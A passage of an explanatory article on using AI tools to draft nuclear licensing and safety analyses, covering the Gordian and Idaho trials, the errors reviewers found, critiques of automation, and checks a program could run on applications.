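Gordian also flagged missing, incomplete and inconsistent information in its sources, though neither account lists the gaps. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the application was incomplete because the preliminary analysis was incomplete too, not because the tool had failed. That is a fair defence of a conversion tool, but it also means that a hazard missing from the original analysis would probably be missing from the application, unless its absence made the sources inconsistent or left a required section empty.

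One expert reviewed the pages for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar, and said they were what he or she would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. The spokesperson acknowledged that Gordian sometimes confused safety limits with normal operating ranges. For the pressure vessel whose safety valve opens at 2.6 bar, the normal range might end at 2.2 bar. If an operating manual listed 2.6 bar as the top of the normal range, operators could use up the whole safety margin without breaking any rule.

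The department published no error rate, so the expert's verdict is hard to interpret. A first draft with one serious error in every 50 pages would have about four such errors, and most of its pages would still look good. The department is developing a scoring system to grade Gordian's output and a second AI tool to review documents against NRC guidance.

The comparison of one day with four to six weeks also leaves out the expert's review and the time spent writing Gordian's instructions. If checking a page against its sources takes 15 minutes, 208 pages would take 52 hours, or six and a half working days. That would still be much faster than the usual process.

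### The reactor protection system that went missing

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate trial at Idaho National Laboratory and reports much more about its errors. The researchers used an unfinished Microsoft tool to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The tool ran on GPT-4o because the government's secure cloud did not yet allow anything newer.

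The draft put the limit on leaks from the containment building at 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the design document set it at 5,500. It also described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, and gave a power of 600 megawatts for a test facility limited to 20. Reviewers found leftover instructions and bits of conversation between AI agents in the text. Important design data were missing, some because they did not exist yet and others because they were in tables and figures that the tool could not read.

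Sinha Roy and colleagues then gave the same instructions for one section to two newer models, and both got the leak limit right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received full marks on all four measures. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The omission lowered its scores on other measures, but it still received five out of five for factual correctness, since a section that leaves something out can still have every fact right.

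The tool's search settings also affected what it left out and what it added. When it used only the passages that matched a request most closely, it left out the building's wind and snow loads. When it accepted loose matches, it added features common at nuclear plants, such as a secondary control centre, without clear support in the design documents. These comparisons used a single section, so they show what can happen but not how often.

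The nuclear safety specialists who reviewed the chapter still estimated that starting from it would save about half the time of writing one by hand, but nobody timed the two methods.

### Writing as a way of understanding

The strongest objection to such tools is that a company comes to understand its plant by producing its licence application. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf make this argument in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), published four months before the Everstar announcement, and it applies however few errors the tools make. The principle behind licensing is that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them." An engineer who has to explain why a cooling system is adequate may discover that it isn't, which they might miss if they only read a fluent explanation.

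They also expect reviewers to miss subtle errors and omissions, because people tend to trust what a machine produces. They suggest that reviewing carefully enough to overcome this tendency could take longer than writing the document without AI. Both support nuclear energy, according to the AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants*. The institute's later *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in this work.

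Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model had to answer factual questions from memory and got fewer than half right. Gordian works from documents, and newer models with the right documents made far fewer mistakes in the Idaho comparison. A ban would also prevent low-risk uses, such as having a model search a finished application for contradictions.

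The argument about understanding is harder to dismiss, but there is little direct evidence for or against it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked at research on using models to write or assess safety arguments. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, Graydon and Lehman found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise it. One way to test the argument would be to have one team write a safety analysis and another review a model's draft, then ask both about an accident that neither document covers.

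*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes good safety arguments that people produce because they struggled from those they produce despite struggling. Converting an analysis from one agency's format to another's seems to involve mostly the second kind of struggle, because whoever wrote the original has already done the thinking. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection therefore has less force against the Everstar trial than against tools that write the original analysis.

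The Idaho tool was meant to do that, and the Energy Department wants to extend Gordian to preliminary safety analyses. Sinha Roy and colleagues count it as an advantage that their project team, which had no nuclear safety specialists, could produce a usable draft. Guerra and Khlaaf would see this as a warning sign, because a company could then produce a convincing safety analysis without having anyone who understands the plant well enough to write one.

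The department describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and plans to shift experts' work from writing to refining and reviewing. Everstar's chief executive, Kevin Kong, stressed that regulatory review could become faster. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* quotes the NRC's Nicholas Buggs, who said of AI tools in general that experts are "always validating, always looking at the outputs". These statements cover who will catch the errors, but not how experts who only review will come to understand a plant as well as those who write.

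### What a program can check in an application

Much of the reviewing does not require an expert. A program can check several parts of an application without a language model, though each check leaves something for a person to judge.

| Part of the application | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | The results follow from the stated inputs, and the units agree | Whether the inputs and the method suit this reactor |
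| Cross-references | Every section, table and document mentioned exists, and each quantity has the same value throughout | Whether that value is right |
| Citations | Every claim has one, and any number in the claim appears in the cited passage | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| Systems | Every system described is on the plant's equipment list, and every system on the list is described | Whether the list is complete |
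| Hazards | Every listed hazard has a safeguard, and every safeguard has evidence that it works | Whether the safeguard is adequate, and whether a hazard is missing |

These checks would have caught several of the errors in the Idaho trial. The design document contains 5,500 but not 10,500, so comparing the numbers would have flagged the leak limit. Comparing the text with the equipment list would have revealed the boric acid system that the reactor doesn't have and the protection system that GPT-5.2 left out. The Microsoft tool had a feature for checking a whole document, but it was not working during the trial.

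Tetteh and colleagues' tool already uses checks of this kind. It looks for missing links between hazards and constraints, references to unverified standards, and vague requirements such as "the system should be safe". If it finds an error, it won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer overrides the block and records a reason. But these checks concern wording and structure, so a clearly worded constraint with the wrong limit would pass.

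Comparing numbers also wouldn't reveal that Gordian had confused safety limits with operating ranges, because both numbers appear in the source. To catch that error, engineers would have to label each value in the source documents as a safety limit or an operating range. The Energy Department expects document standards to change so that AI tools can read and cite sources properly, and labels like these would also let an ordinary program check the tools' output.
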